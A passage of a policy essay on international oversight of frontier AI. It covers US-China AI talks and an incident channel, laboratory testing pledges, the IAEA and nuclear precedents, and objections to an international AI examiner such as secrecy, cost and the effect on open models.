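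*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) points out that the United States and China did not sign a formal AI agreement. They even used different names for their dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House announcing a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and the Chinese government announcing an "AI" one.

The AI dialogue is part of the two countries' trade talks, under Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng. The Chinese Commerce Ministry's statement, in Wallstreetcn's *商务部美大司负责人解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果* (2026), describes it alongside coal imports, extra flights and tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods from each side. This means senior officials with authority lead the AI talks, but a trade dispute could interrupt them. The current truce on some tariffs and other trade restrictions runs until 10 January 2027.

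In mid-November the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the incident channel, which incidents would count or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents. Otherwise the official responsible for sending the warning might never hear about the incident.

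Yuyuan Tantian, a Chinese commentary account, described a more ambitious agenda after speaking to people involved in the negotiations. Its article on Wallstreetcn, *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, listed three topics for the November talks: a shared definition of major risk, rules for reporting incidents, and participation by more countries. The reporting rules would cover which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens if a government fails to report one. Other countries could copy any rules that the United States and China agreed on, although the channel itself would not help a country such as Australia.

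Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should cooperate to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI. No written statement from the talks included that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

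Competition continued alongside the talks. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that his administration restricted Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips the same week.

The next session of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Public reports do not make clear whether it took place. Bessent had expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Three days before the planned session, Gilad Abiri argued in a Caixin opinion article, *中美人工智能对话,下一步该谈什么* (2026), that they should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. If the two countries agreed on that, their examiners could check developers against the same requirements, though each country could still examine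 only its own companies.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected even that sort of progress to stop well short of an arms control treaty for AI, which he called "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and China offered to host it in Shanghai. Its stated aims were to help countries develop AI, narrow the gap between rich and poor countries and coordinate rules. It might appeal to governments that want chips and training more than inspections, but China did not propose that it examine laboratories. The United States would probably refuse to give a body based in Shanghai access to American models.

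### What the laboratories have promised

The companies have accepted outside testing in principle. On 9 November, France's presidency announced a joint text that Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and three other companies had agreed to sign. According to Libnanews (2026), developers promised to disclose known risks and plan ways to interrupt their models. Their evaluations should cover malicious use and loss of control, and a public directory would include non-sensitive results. The announcement included no timetable or penalties.

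The voluntary White House accord of September might let a company appoint an international body as its auditor, but the company may be more comfortable with a private firm that wants to be rehired the next year. If customers and governments treat the firm's audit as sufficient, the company will have less reason to invite anyone else.

Laboratories have some reasons to want an international examiner. A company that delays a model over safety concerns may lose customers to a rival that does not, so it benefits if the same checks apply to both. One respected evaluation could also spare it from repeating similar tests for dozens of governments. Both benefits are small unless most of its competitors take part, including the Chinese ones.

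Even a willing laboratory has to consider its own government, as Anthropic appears to have done when the White House asked it to keep new models from British testers.

Britain hopes to make progress through the G20, which it will chair in 2027. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to put AI near the top of the agenda and draw on AISI's expertise to advance international standards. Unlike the September call, the G20 includes the United States and China. It works by consensus, so either country could weaken a proposal, and it has no permanent staff, so others would have to carry the proposal out. Finance offers a useful precedent. In 2009 G20 leaders set up the Financial Stability Board to coordinate national regulators, without giving it power to inspect banks.

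Euronews reported that Guterres wants a global framework within a year, but his term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor would have to persuade governments to meet the deadline.

### Did the IAEA show that rivals can agree?

The United States and the Soviet Union both joined the IAEA at the height of the Cold War, which Accascina and others cite as proof that hostile powers can create an inspectorate. But neither agreed to open its own weapons programme to the agency.

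In June 1946 the American representative Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority that would own or manage all potentially dangerous nuclear activities and could inspect other sites. No country could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on the plan.

The Soviet Union had no bomb and wanted the existing ones banned and destroyed first. It also objected to inspections that reached deep into its economy and to losing its veto. In December 1946 the UN's Atomic Energy Commission backed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan got no further because it needed Soviet support in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

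China could raise a similar objection to AI inspections today, because controls that started while the United States was ahead might keep China behind. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, noted that China was close enough to believe it could catch up. China would have even less reason to accept a chip registry that also helped Washington enforce export controls.

President Eisenhower made a more modest proposal in December 1953, and it succeeded. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech at the UN, he suggested that the nuclear powers contribute uranium to an international agency, which would help other countries use it for medicine, farming and electricity. Under the IAEA's Statute of 1957, safeguards applied mainly to projects that the agency had assisted or that governments asked it to inspect.

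Each group of countries gained something from the arrangement:

| | What they gained | Inspections they had to accept |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Influence over civilian nuclear programmes abroad and a market for American reactors | None of its own weapons programme |
| Soviet Union | A regular seat on the agency's board and, later, inspections in West Germany | None of its own weapons programme |
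| Countries without nuclear weapons | Technical help and some assurance about their neighbours | At first, only projects covered by specific agreements; under the NPT, all nuclear material in peaceful activities |

Countries took on the wider duty only after the NPT opened for signature in 1968, 22 years after Baruch's proposal. By then Washington and Moscow shared an interest in preventing more countries from getting the bomb. China, one of the five nuclear-weapon states the treaty exempted from comprehensive inspections, joined the IAEA only in 1984 and the treaty only in 1992.

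That bargain would not work for frontier AI, because most of the laboratories that need examining are in the two countries that would exempt themselves. The IAEA is much better evidence that rivals will cooperate to inspect other countries than that they will accept inspections themselves.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is a closer precedent for mutual inspection. American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites, and each side permanently stationed inspectors outside one of the other's factories. Missiles are easier to count than copies of a model, and the agreement came almost four decades after the first Soviet bomb. The treaty nevertheless suggests that the United States and China may find it easier to negotiate reciprocal visits than access for a UN agency, since each government would know what it was getting in return.

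### How strong are the objections?

The American government has better reasons to oppose an international body than the word "globalist" suggests. If American laboratories are well ahead, inspecting them would expose more valuable secrets than inspecting Chinese ones. Foreign governments could use a critical report as an excuse to exclude American products. American voters would also have little control over examiners who could damage one of the country's most important industries.

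Some of these risks are manageable. Examiners could work in sealed computing facilities and publish only agreed results. They would not need power to license a model or stop its release, so accepting them would not amount to global control of AI. The United States would also gain reliable information about unreleased Chinese models, which it must now learn about mainly through spies or voluntary disclosures. That information becomes more valuable as China catches up. A government that expects to stay far ahead has less reason to open its own laboratories in exchange. This may explain why Trump's confidence has helped make talks possible but has not made inspections attractive.

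Vadim Kozyulin, of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, thinks an IAEA for AI is unlikely because he considers verification of a comprehensive ban technically almost impossible (Lenta.ru, *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили*, 2026). He argues that developers may keep advanced work secret, while huge numbers of people can use the resulting models and build them into other systems. The same model can also have civilian and military uses.

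He is right about tracking every model and every use, but examiners could start with the large data centres that train the most capable models. They would not need to track every user to discover that a training run had produced a dangerous model. That discovery might not stay useful for long. AISI found that open models performed about as well as closed ones released four to seven months earlier. Examinations could therefore give governments several months to repair vulnerable systems, but could not permanently stop the capability from spreading.

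AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights organisation in Berlin, worries that negotiations will distract governments from what they can do now. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, argued that governments were losing control of companies rather than of a technology. According to cash.ch, he said a global agreement would take years while the companies carried on as before. He wanted the EU and the United States to enforce existing laws, including hacking laws, and hold developers liable. He said prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions would quickly end the irresponsible behaviour.

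Governments should enforce those laws without waiting for a treaty. The European Commission already has powers to examine models and fine their developers, and its president signed the September call, so people can reasonably ask how often it has used them. But prosecutions would be a poor substitute for international examination. They usually begin after somebody has suffered harm, and Australia cannot make an American prosecutor bring a case. The threat of prison may also make employees less willing to report mistakes. A government can enforce the law while it negotiates, provided that companies cannot use the talks to justify postponing investigations or new rules.

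The fourth worry is that international examinations would protect the companies that asked for them. OpenAI and Anthropic can afford lawyers, secure rooms and staff to answer examiners' questions. Their engineers would probably help write the tests, since they understand frontier models best. Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that he worried most about a handful of companies and countries holding powerful AI that others lacked. He saw open models as part of the answer, but rules designed for companies that keep their weights private could make open models impossible to publish.

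A flat fee would make this problem worse. The earlier budget was $5.9 million per model, about 8 per cent of the example training run's $75 million computing cost. At the same chip price, a run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $21 million, so the fee would add 28 per cent. Charging every developer 8 per cent of its computing cost would reduce the smaller company's bill to about $1.7 million. The body could also exempt small training runs unless tests gave it a specific reason for concern, and publish its methods so companies outside the leading group could prepare.

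Countries have similar fears. India refused to join the NPT because it let five states keep nuclear weapons and denied them to everyone else. Governments without frontier laboratories may see a strict AI treaty as another attempt by the leading countries to preserve their advantage, especially if it restricts chip sales. The leaders who signed the September call tried to address this by asking for access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation in every region. To convince these governments, a new body would have to offer them more than warnings about American and Chinese models. It could train their examiners, test the models they use and give them a vote on its standards.
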